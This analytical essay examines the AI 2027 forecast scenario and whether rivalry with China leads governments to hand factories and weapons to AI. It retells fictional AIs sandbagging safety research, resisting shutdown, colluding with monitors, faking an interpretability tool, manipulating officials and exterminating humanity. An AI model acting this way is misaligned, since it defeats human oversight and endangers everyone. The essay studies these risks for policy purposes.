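# Rivalry with China and the handover of factories and weapons to AI in AI 2027

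## The AI 2027 scenario up to the end of 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast of the near future of AI, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows an American AI company and its Chinese rival from mid-2025 to October 2027, going month by month through most of 2027, and then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the Americans keep using an AI that some of its makers suspect of deceiving them. In the slowdown ending, they return to weaker models that they can check.

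In AI 2027's race ending, the United States and China each decide in 2028 to put AI in charge of weapons production and of zones full of robot factories, a step that leads to human extinction. The obvious explanation is that each government fears the other, and whether that is right matters a good deal for policy. If fear of a rival leads governments to give up so much control, a treaty between the two could prevent it. If they would do it anyway, for the money or because the AI is persuasive, a treaty that only eased the rivalry would leave most of the danger in place.

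### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021, before he worked there, he wrote a shorter scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted a fair amount well in advance, including American export controls on AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that he left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, rewrote the team's material in livelier prose. The other authors are Eli Lifland, who tops the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition; Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI policy organisation; and Romeo Dean, who was then finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote the scenario because they knew of no good one that tried to follow events all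 the way through.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments and companies in a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, and it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

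The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings, and its authors do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, according to its website. The group has since published a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, describing what it thinks governments should do.

A detailed scenario like AI 2027 can show that a chain of events is coherent and expose steps that a vaguer prediction would skip, but it cannot show that the chain is likely, because each added detail could turn out differently. Its authors are also less confident about the later parts. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research itself in the scenario, and the authors think progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe. They compare forecasting events after October 2027 to predicting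 the chess moves of a much better player. The decision about factories and weapons falls in this last and most speculative period, so it is best read as a detailed hypothesis about how governments might behave.

The year in the title was the authors' most likely date for AI at the level of top human experts, but their median dates were later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By the following January, they had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI worth more to a company than the best human research team would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually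 all tasks before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

### Misalignment and superintelligence

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. This can happen because developers don't write a modern AI's goals directly into its code. They train a very large neural network on text and then on tasks, strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, and afterwards study how it behaves. In the story, the leading company lists the goals and rules its models should follow in a document called the Spec. It can train a model on the Spec, but it can't look inside the model to confirm that it has adopted those goals and rules.

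Kokotajlo and colleagues trace the problem to how the models are scored in training. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and only a small part aims at honesty. Outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. It therefore rewards models for looking good, and the gap between how good they look and how good they are widens as they become more capable.

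The models become misaligned over several generations. Agent-2, from early 2027, is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 distorts the truth and hides evidence of its failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4, which arrives in September, understands that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them. Roughly, it wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It doesn't hate people, but it disregards their preferences, much as most humans disregard those of insects. It does most of its assigned work well, partly because its makers would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful, so they can infer very little from its good work about what it would do with more power.

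This is one hypothesis among several. AI 2027 notes that researchers do not agree on what goals such systems would develop, and that it gives a specific account because a concrete story needs one.

AI 2027 defines superintelligence as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the scenario, it arrives in December 2027, nine months after an AI matches the best human programmers at far greater speed. The company sets hundreds of thousands of copies of that March AI to work on designing better AI. By June, the copies make about a year of ordinary progress in algorithms every month. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, make about a year of progress every week.

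### OpenBrain, DeepCent and the stolen model

The fictional company OpenBrain stands for whichever American firm is in the lead, with its domestic competitors three to nine months behind, and the equally fictional DeepCent stands for China's strongest developers. A shortage of computing power holds DeepCent back, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power and is about six months behind. The Chinese leadership responds by nationalising AI research. It merges the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent and starts moving its chips to one guarded site beside a nuclear power plant.

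In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain's datacenters, using an insider's credentials to copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain notices and tells the White House. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. From then on American officials treat AI as an arms race, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

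The theft does not permanently close the gap between DeepCent and OpenBrain, because DeepCent has too few chips to exploit what it stole. In August 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times faster than it would be with humans alone, and OpenBrain's 25 times faster.

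DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain. Over those two months, OpenBrain's speed-up rose from 10 to 25 times, so the gap equals something like three years of work on algorithms at the old human pace. Officials on both sides therefore believe that a small lead in AI now could mean a decisive lead in weapons later. The US government draws up a plan to seize the computing power of the trailing American companies and give it to OpenBrain, and asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese datacenters. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips.

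So far, the scenario's technical predictions about China have held up better than its political ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that China was about seven months behind on a composite measure of AI ability, close to the six months in the scenario. It still thought 12% was a reasonable guess for China's share of computing power. But the group, whose members say they are not China experts, had seen no sign that the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects or made chips an overriding priority. This is a significant miss because rivalry with China is central to the scenario. It does not settle how Washington would behave, since American officials could fear a Chinese national effort that did not exist.

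### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them. Copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when the researchers add random noise to them, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that research badly. Probes that read its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to. None of this is proof, and the probes are prone to false alarms.

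The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 until they understand what is going on. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, the public protests, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers tell the Committee that everything now depends on an AI they cannot trust. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind, so a pause would give up America's lead. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

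The Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 against in the slowdown ending. Two changed votes would reverse either result, so AI 2027 does not present rivalry as making the outcome inevitable, even with China so close behind.

The Committee also has a motive to race besides rivalry with China. According to a plot summary by the AI Futures Project, the company leaders and senior defence officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The argument about China supports what these people would want for themselves, and the story doesn't show how many of the six votes it influenced.

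### Agent-5 and the off switch

The safety fixes that follow remove the warning signs without solving the underlying problem. Agent-4's main job is now to design its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain expects Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 builds it with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. By November OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Agent-5. Older models still monitor them, but Agent-2, which does most of the monitoring, is far too weak for the task, and Agent-4, which is also supposed to monitor Agent-5, is colluding with it.

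Agent-5 then works to earn the Committee's trust. It gives the Committee a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool passes every test the humans can devise, but it falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also offers better power plants, profitable products, untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive win in the arms race, and the Committee grants it more autonomy in all these areas. DeepCent's lag has grown to three months, and the President rejects a Chinese offer of a pause.

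In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day doing so. Agent-5 slants its advice and brokers favours between politicians. AI 2027 says that within a few months most senior officials will trust it as an adviser and would find losing it disabling.

Despite its influence, Agent-5 does not attempt an open coup. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it could plausibly launch one at this point, but that people could probably still "pull the plug". Agent-5 runs on datacenter chips that people make and replace when they fail, and people keep the power stations going. In the story, OpenBrain's computers draw up to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, roughly the output of six big nuclear reactors. Officials had also agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters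 where anything looked suspicious. Humans still have the nuclear weapons and most of the other means of acting on the physical world.

However clever it is, Agent-5 would still need people to run the grid and the chip plants, even if its coup succeeded and nobody reached the switch in time. If it killed them or they refused to work, its hardware would eventually stop. Before it can do without people, it needs machines that can build and repair other machines, and it needs weapons to be safe from people. It can wait for both, because a delay of a few years would set back its goals almost not at all, whereas a failed coup might stop it permanently.

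In AI 2027, humans can still cut the power in December 2027, yet the scenario also calls that month probably the last in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. These claims are in some tension, but they can both be true if, from about then on, the officials who can cut the power are no longer willing to. On that reading, Agent-5 has won the political contest before the first robot factory is built, and the decisions of 2028 give it the physical means to make its victory permanent.

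## How control of factories and weapons passes to AI in the two endings

### China's offer of a pause

In the race ending, the two governments come closest to avoiding the handover in November 2027, when China asks for a pause. Chinese diplomats had raised arms control in August, but American officials preferred to extend their own lead. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's General Secretary wants a treaty because a sufficiently advanced American AI could easily topple his government, and because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their arguments about misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions, which the story doesn't specify, in return for a pause by both countries.

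Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

The Americans apparently refuse the mutual pause because they expect to win. Their lead is longer than it was in October, when the argument against shelving Agent-4 was that China could take the lead if America paused alone. A pause that bound both countries would have removed much of that danger, provided each could check on the other, so fear of China does not explain the refusal very well. A government that feared losing would have a much stronger reason to accept the pause than one that expected to win.

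### The warning about Chinese weapons

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations, and it has subverted the system that monitors it. OpenBrain has released it to the public after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) correctly showed that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case doesn't cover Agent-5's own intentions. The economy is booming, and people who predicted disaster are now mocked.

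Only DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, understands what is happening. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. The race ending doesn't describe how they negotiate this. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 approaches the American AI in an easily deniable way, perhaps with euphemisms in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand.

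Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that DeepCent's AI is helping China build a frightening new arsenal, including drones, robots, interceptors, better hypersonic missiles and the means for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises that within a few months it can supply weapons to counter them. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

The AI Futures Project does not say whether Agent-5's report is true, but it could be. If each government arms because its AI has warned it about the other government, each warning helps make the other accurate. Because the AIs have an agreement with each other, the arms race they recommend is also less risky for them than for their governments. The two countries eventually make peace partly because the AIs never wanted to fight each other.

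Agent-5 also proposes offensive weapons. Perhaps a few thousand undersea drones would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, so that the enemy could not retaliate after a first strike. Agent-5 has just accused China of seeking much the same ability, and Beijing would have good reason to fear it. Agent-5 also suggests a swarm of small self-guided drones that a few spies could smuggle to within several kilometres of a datacenter or military base.

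The offer also includes military roles for Agent-5 itself. It would analyse the intelligence that close to a million people now process, run espionage and counterespionage, and take part in command and control, because it has been by far the best American strategist in every wargame.

The commanders are uncomfortable about letting a system act without a person approving each decision. Under the circumstances, they set their discomfort aside and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the companies that supply them. AI 2027 doesn't specify which decisions they hand over.

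### Zones run by AI

To arm faster, both countries create networks of special economic zones, where they waive the red tape that would normally slow down new factories and laboratories. AI acts as central planner in these zones.

At first the zones need a great deal of human labour and money. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move in, attracted by very high salaries and a share of the profits. Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know. Although the governments set up the zones for military reasons, many of the workers and investors take part to make money.

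Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes to building more capacity, and the rest goes to weapons and consumer goods. The result is a robot economy of AI-run factories, mines and machines that mostly produce more of themselves. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million new robots a month, roughly the rate at which the United States builds cars. If this economy had to supply itself, it would take about a year to double in size, and trade with the human economy shortens that time. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster than countries did in the Second World War.

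Putting most of the capacity into growth can make military sense. If the number of factories doubles every year, a country that waits two years before switching to weapons will have four times as many factories to make them in. But this fits poorly with the promise of protection within a few months, and it suits Agent-5 very well. Every factory that builds robots brings closer the point when the AIs no longer need humans, whatever the government's reason for approving it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo called reaching that point an important strategic change.

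### The treaty and Consensus-1

By 2029 both countries have large arsenals of new weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, long-range missiles, and systems to intercept those missiles. The rest of the world watches in horror. Then, after much debate in which AIs assist both sides, America and China agree to end the build-up.

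The superintelligences themselves propose, as the treaty's central term, that the two countries replace both AIs with a successor called Consensus-1. The two AIs jointly design Consensus-1 and the hardware it will run on. Its goal is supposed to be for America, China and everyone else to flourish.

An appendix to the scenario explains how such a treaty could work between governments that don't trust each other. Cheating would become more dangerous as each side replaced more of its AI infrastructure with infrastructure that enforces the treaty. If one side cheated when both had replaced 30%, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at the same time. Either side could hide a few datacenters, but once most of its infrastructure was running the new AI, the AI would search for them.

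The method works only if the new AI's builders can be relied on to give it the goals in the treaty. In the race ending, two misaligned AIs build it and instead give it a compromise between their own goals. International monitors can watch America replace the chips that ran Agent-5, but this doesn't show them Consensus-1's goals. The treaty also leaves Consensus-1 without a rival, so people lose any protection that having two AIs with different goals might have given them.

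The treaty ends the arms race but leaves the zones in place. By late 2029 they are overcrowded with robots and factories, and governments around the world allow new ones. Early investors are now trillionaires, so governments are easily persuaded without a military argument. In early 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into places where people live, helped by the trillions of dollars at stake and its hold on governments and the media. A few months later it finds the remaining humans too much of an obstacle. It kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

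### What the authors say about motives

In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project describes the race with China as an "excuse" the AI uses to get itself deployed ever more broadly. It adds that persuading people is not very difficult, because they wanted to deploy the AI anyway. The summary also mentions the AI's outstanding test results and the government's hope of better decisions and greater efficiency. All of these could persuade a government even if it had no rival.

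The scenario's appendix on persuasion supports a similar reading. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 mostly does ordinary lobbying and office politics. It is far better at them than any human, but according to the appendix, the story would still make sense if it were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. If a lobbyist could persuade the officials, they must have been close to agreeing already.

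Agent-5 still relied heavily on technical deception that no lobbyist could carry out. In 2027, it faked a tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The same appendix also names China among the worries that compete for officials' attention with the question of whether to trust Agent-5. Rivalry could therefore help Agent-5 even if no official ever cited it as a reason.

In interviews, the authors gave the arms race more weight. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat (2025) suggested to Kokotajlo that governments would be unable to resist the promise of trillions of dollars, even with protesters massed outside the zones. Kokotajlo said that this was the team's guess, but that the continuing arms race was part of the reason. He imagined a president whose AIs forecast that they could transform the economy in one year if he did as they asked, or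 in ten if he left the regulations alone. He thought competition with China would make the president very sympathetic to the faster plan.

In the interview with Patel, Alexander said that without an arms race, the AIs would be more likely to stay in their datacenter until somebody gave them permission to leave. He expected them to get out sooner because they would press for permission and governments would worry about competitors.

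These statements are compatible if the race mainly affects timing. Without a rival, people might still want to deploy the AI, as the summary says, but take much longer to do it. In Kokotajlo's example the difference is nine years, which would give people a long time to discover that an AI is lying. But Agent-5 would also have nine more years to entrench itself among the officials who rely on it.

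### The same step in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the Committee shuts down Agent-4, and OpenBrain rebuilds from weaker models whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 DeepCent has AIs of similar ability. But the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to take over most of the computing power of the five next-largest American AI companies. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

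China now fears falling permanently behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, and both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement. They still end up doing nothing, because neither government wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the technical checks would catch the other cheating.

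By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Its developers have good grounds to think it is aligned. When American leaders ask it for a way forward, it sets out three:

- Keep American AI bottled up while China deploys its own aggressively, and end up far behind.
- Race hard until America can crush China militarily or bring it down from within, at the risk that China starts a war first, possibly a nuclear one.
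- Make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants, avoids the risk of war and leaves more time to manage AI safely.

The President consults his advisers and the Committee and chooses to race, a strategy the story calls "We win, they lose". He reasons that China may not go to war, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. DeepCent-1, China's AI model at the time, is making similar arguments in Beijing. Both countries announce special economic zones where AIs can build a robot economy without the usual red tape.

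In the race ending, Agent-5 has to frighten the generals with a report about Chinese weapons. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 tells the President about the risk of war and offers him a deal, but he still chooses the arms race. AI 2027 therefore suggests that honest advice would not have been enough to prevent the special economic zones.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion, so it can buy the car factories it needs with a fraction of a percent of its shares, and their owners are eager for the profits and the new designs. Converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Within the story, production is forecast to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028, about half a year before it reaches that figure in the race ending. The forecast counts everything from humanoids to specialised assembly equipment, so it may not be strictly comparable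 with the race ending's figure. Still, retreating to safer models in October does not seem to have delayed robot production.

The zones are running by May, and the Pentagon gets priority for the robots. Most of them work in factories and on construction sites, but many are drones and missiles. The robot army is much smaller than the human armies but far more advanced, and the public grows more afraid of it. The arms race forces both governments to keep going and to trust their AIs more and more.

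In July DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4, the American superintelligence, that it is misaligned and would betray China in exchange for very little. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They hide the bargain inside a public peace treaty. As in the race ending, a new AI called Consensus-1 will enforce the treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, so the American government knows about the bargain when it signs, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

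Both countries start replacing their chips in August. The arms build-up has slowed by September, but robots and factories are still growing exponentially in number in October. Around 2030, the AIs on both sides plan a bloodless coup, supported by drones, that overthrows the Chinese government. People survive and mostly prosper under a world government that the United States effectively controls.

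### What comparing the endings can show

In both endings of AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones in 2028, during an arms race, and let AI direct the factories. The robot economy continues after the treaty. The largest difference is that the American AI is aligned with its overseers in only one ending, so in the scenario the zones don't depend on an AI deceiving the American government. The comparison shows less about the Chinese government, because DeepCent-2 is misaligned in both endings.

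Both endings of AI 2027 include rivalry with China, so comparing them cannot show whether rivalry is necessary for the handover. AI 2027 has no ending in which China is years behind, or in which the two countries agree to pause before the zones are built. In either case, the American government might have built the zones anyway, or built them five years later under stricter rules.

One team wrote both endings from the same starting point, with the same beliefs about how governments behave in an arms race, so the endings aren't separate pieces of evidence even where they agree. Anyone who expects rivalry to produce zones like these will put them in every story with a close rival. Their appearance in both endings shows only how firmly the team holds that belief.

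The months after each treaty come closest to testing whether the robot economy needs an arms race, since rivalry eases and the economy keeps growing. By then, however, the factories exist and investors have made fortunes from them, and in the race ending the AI has also captured the governments. AI 2027 therefore suggests that an established robot economy can grow without an arms race, but it leaves open whether governments would have approved the first zones without one.

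### Four things to explain

The handover combines four outcomes that may have different causes: whether the factories are built, how fast they are built, what rules apply, and who is in command.

In both endings, people have commercial and military reasons to build the factories. Investors and factory owners want the profits, workers want the wages, and the Pentagon wants the weapons. Without the military reason, the commercial ones would remain, though they might lead to different factories in different places.

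Rivalry with China most obviously affects how fast the handover happens. Kokotajlo's president compares a wait of one year with a wait of ten, and a rival makes the longer wait look dangerous. A government without a rival might still prefer to get rich quickly, but it would lose less by waiting.

In the zones, governments waive the regulations that slow construction, and they also let AI do the planning. A government could do the first without the second. For instance, it could drop the permits and zoning laws but keep human planners and a limit on the number of robots. Wanting to build quickly is a good reason to cut red tape, but it is a reason to hand over the planning only if human planners would slow things down too much.

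Control of the factories and weapons depends on who can order them to stop and whether they would obey. People keep formal authority in both endings, but in the race ending their leaders only go through the motions of leading. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 follows a committee of between ten and twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President. Once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human military, whoever controls the AIs could use it to stage a coup. But the committee can still order its machines to stop. Since the factories, special economic zones and weapons are much the same in both endings, this control is the main reason people survive only in the slowdown ending.

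## The view that rivalry with China is what makes governments agree

In his interview with Douthat, Kokotajlo explained the pressure of rivalry by supposing that America and China both had superintelligence, but one kept it locked away while the other let it design weapons and manage new robot factories. After a year or so, he thought, the country that held back would have no chance of competing. Its rival would make cheaper and better products and have fleets of stealth drones that could destroy its air force and army. The rival's new defences, perhaps laser arrays, might also shoot down the first country's nuclear missiles, so that country could no longer deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

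A government that believed this could approve the handover without trusting its own AI very much, as long as it thought refusing was more dangerous. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that if China built a self-replicating army of robots and America didn't, America would lose wars. He expected leaders to realise this eventually, because their superintelligences would work it out and tell them. An honest AI could therefore give much the same warning as Agent-5.

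Alexander makes a similar argument about economic growth. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he supposes that an economy might grow by 50% a year if superintelligence automated it fully and by 25% if the government was half-hearted about automation. He writes that if China was also close to superintelligence, delaying by more than about a year would be "slow-motion national suicide".

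Rivalry also limits how cautious a government can be. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Kokotajlo described several policies a president might choose in 2028 or 2029. By default, the government would put AI in charge of military work and build robot factories "so that we can beat China". A more careful president might add safety rules, but only rules that cause a delay of a few months at most, because a longer delay would let China win. That president would still hand over the factories, but slightly later.

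Alexander and Kokotajlo both expect fear of China to make governments much readier to agree to the handover, but neither thinks rivalry is the only cause. Alexander says superintelligences would be good enough at politics to get most of what they wanted anyway, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that ordinary economic competition would push governments toward it even without China.

### Two versions from outside the AI 2027 team

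Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar pressure four years before AI 2027 in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In his story, AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and investors invest heavily for fear of missing out. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to decide what to buy. People expect AI to control the drones in battle, because the fighting will be too fast for humans to follow. The American defence establishment is frightened because it has no idea what a war would now look like. But its top priority is to make sure the boom goes as fast in America as in China, because falling even a few years behind could mean "national irrelevance".

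In Christiano's story, AIs learn to produce results that look good to people and on sensors, and they eventually take control of the sensors. The reports are then perfect, even though the humans are dead or powerless. Long before that, officials keep the boom going for reasons they could have thought of without an AI's help, so no AI has to exaggerate the Chinese threat.

Military competition plays a smaller role in Christiano's story than in AI 2027. Investors start the boom, and rivalry with China mostly discourages the government from slowing it down. Christiano wasn't making a forecast. He wrote that in the story alignment was harder, and society handled AI more competently, than he expected.

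*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can't just agree to leave the race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper came out. Under a voluntary moratorium, countries would stop once their AI showed dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking. They expect this to fail because armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to verify the agreement, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret, and would continue too.

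They also describe how competition could gradually erode human control. Organisations that let AI make more of their decisions would outpace those that didn't, and would later find they depended on it too much to take those decisions back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that, instead of racing, states deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any project with that aim. If that worked, a government could hold back without trusting its rival, because it could disable the rival's project. Their argument therefore supports the claim that promises alone won't end the race, but it also implies that the threat of sabotage might.

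### What the argument assumes

The argument that rivalry would lead governments to the handover depends on four premises:

1. Neither government can check what the other is building.
2. Even a short delay could be fatal.
3. Secrecy keeps critics away from the decision.
4. A sense of emergency overrides the people who could normally object.

This view also assumes that a race exists, which several people dispute. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* cites an analysis by the journalist Garrison Lovely that found no substantive proof that China was racing to build AI as capable as people. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says it is hard to call the competition a race because the two countries want such different things from AI.

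Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, also rejects the term "arms race". He told 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. He thinks countries are really competing over whose organisations can adopt the technology successfully. This partly supports the rivalry view, because whoever gives AI the most useful work has an advantage in that competition.

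These objections do more to show that governments shouldn't be afraid than that they won't be. American leaders worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out to favour America, and their successors could make the same mistake about AI. The objections also concern the present, whereas the handover would happen when both countries had superintelligence or were close to it.

### Checking what the other side has

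The AI 2027 team's war games are the main evidence that mistrust would prevent a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in probably most of them, the players strongly wanted some kind of agreement. They worried about misalignment and unemployment, and each side feared that the other would automate its research and build robots and weapons first. But neither side trusted the other not to cheat, perhaps by running self-improving AI in a secret datacenter.

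Kokotajlo himself now provides the best objection to this premise. His team thinks that inspectors could verify the kind of slowdown it recommends in AI 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large datacenters that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new datacenter. A secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones.

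In the team's short scenarios about failed negotiations, the talks fail because America won't let China verify that America is complying. That is a political choice, and another president could make a different one.

Governments would still have to prepare to verify a deal. Kokotajlo points out that because of smuggling, even Beijing might not know where all of China's chips were, so it might be unable to prove it was keeping to a deal it wanted. Inspectors who can count chips also can't necessarily tell what a robot factory will make next month. Verification would work much better before the special economic zones existed, so this premise becomes more accurate the longer governments wait.

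### Whether delay would be fatal

If two economies start out equal and grow at Alexander's two rates, the faster one will be 20% larger after a year and about twice as large after four. A 20% advantage wouldn't normally decide a war between nuclear powers. A delay of about a year would be fatal only if the faster country turned its advantage into weapons that its rival couldn't resist, as Kokotajlo expects. He told Douthat that doubting that an army of superintelligences could undermine nuclear deterrence in a year, with plenty of money and no red tape, was "sticking your head in the sand". But he didn't claim to know how they would do it, so his prediction is a guess about technology that nobody has designed.

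Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. The country that gets it first has a strong incentive to use it immediately, and a rival that expects to come second has an incentive to do something drastic beforehand. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s, while only America had the bomb. Alexander thinks the logic was sound, but America didn't follow it. So governments can decline to act on such reasoning, even when they are about to lose an advantage.

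Kokotajlo gave a partial answer when he told 80,000 Hours that there are strong norms against using nuclear weapons but no strong norm against using superintelligence on a neighbour. I expect this difference to matter more today than in von Neumann's time, when America had recently used two nuclear bombs and the norm against them was still weak.

The premise also leaves out the danger from the AI. Kokotajlo told Patel that he didn't want China to get superintelligence first, but that if America raced as hard as it could, it would lose control of its AIs. By July 2026 he thought that under race conditions, AIs were more likely than not to turn on their makers. A government that agreed with him would have to compare two potentially fatal risks, and racing might well be the worse one. Rivalry therefore leads to the handover only if officials take the Chinese threat much more seriously than the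 threat from their own AI. Agent-5's deception in 2027 has this effect because it makes the AI look safe.

### Secrecy and the missing critics

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that if AI improves as fast as it does in AI 2027, there won't be time for a grassroots safety campaign or legislation. The outcome will then depend on one company's leaders, its safety team and any employees willing to protest. National security officials could object too, but he doesn't expect them to.

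Kokotajlo told Patel that in the scenario, the White House and the company share the decisions, while Congress and the courts are mostly uninformed. About ten specialists inside the company would be responsible for making sure the AI was aligned. He would prefer between 100 and 500, working across companies and non-profits, who could check each other's work. The company and the White House can justify keeping the group small by citing the rivalry, because China could use anything they published.

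But companies have other reasons for secrecy. The AI Futures Project describes OpenBrain as racing both China and its American competitors. Kokotajlo says that real AI companies keep their research secret partly to stay ahead of each other and partly to protect their reputations. A treaty with China would leave both motives in place.

Timing is a bigger problem for this premise. Secrecy matters a great deal in early and mid-2027, when very few people know what OpenBrain has built. By the time of the handover, critics know roughly what is happening and say so, but hardly anyone believes them. So secrecy helps explain how a misaligned AI survives long enough to be offered the factories, but it explains much less about why governments agree to the handover.

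### Emergency powers

Alexander told Patel that liberal norms are hard to maintain in an arms race or a crisis. His example of what governments can do in an emergency is Willow Run, a bomber factory that the US government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years later, it was producing a bomber every hour. It had almost unlimited money and government support, and Alexander expects superintelligences to get both.

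In AI 2027, OpenBrain deliberately encourages this sense of emergency. Kokotajlo said that the company would probably show the president frightening demonstrations early in 2027, to avoid surprising him later and to persuade him to cut red tape. Alexander added that the companies might need the president to protect them from an angry public, and that the way to get that protection was to emphasise national security. Companies that benefit from the fear of China would then be causing some of it.

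Willow Run is good evidence that an emergency can make governments build quickly and waive their usual procedures, but not that they would give up command, because people ran the factory and flew the bombers. There must be another reason a government would want AI in those roles, and the obvious one is that AI would be much better at them, with or without an emergency.

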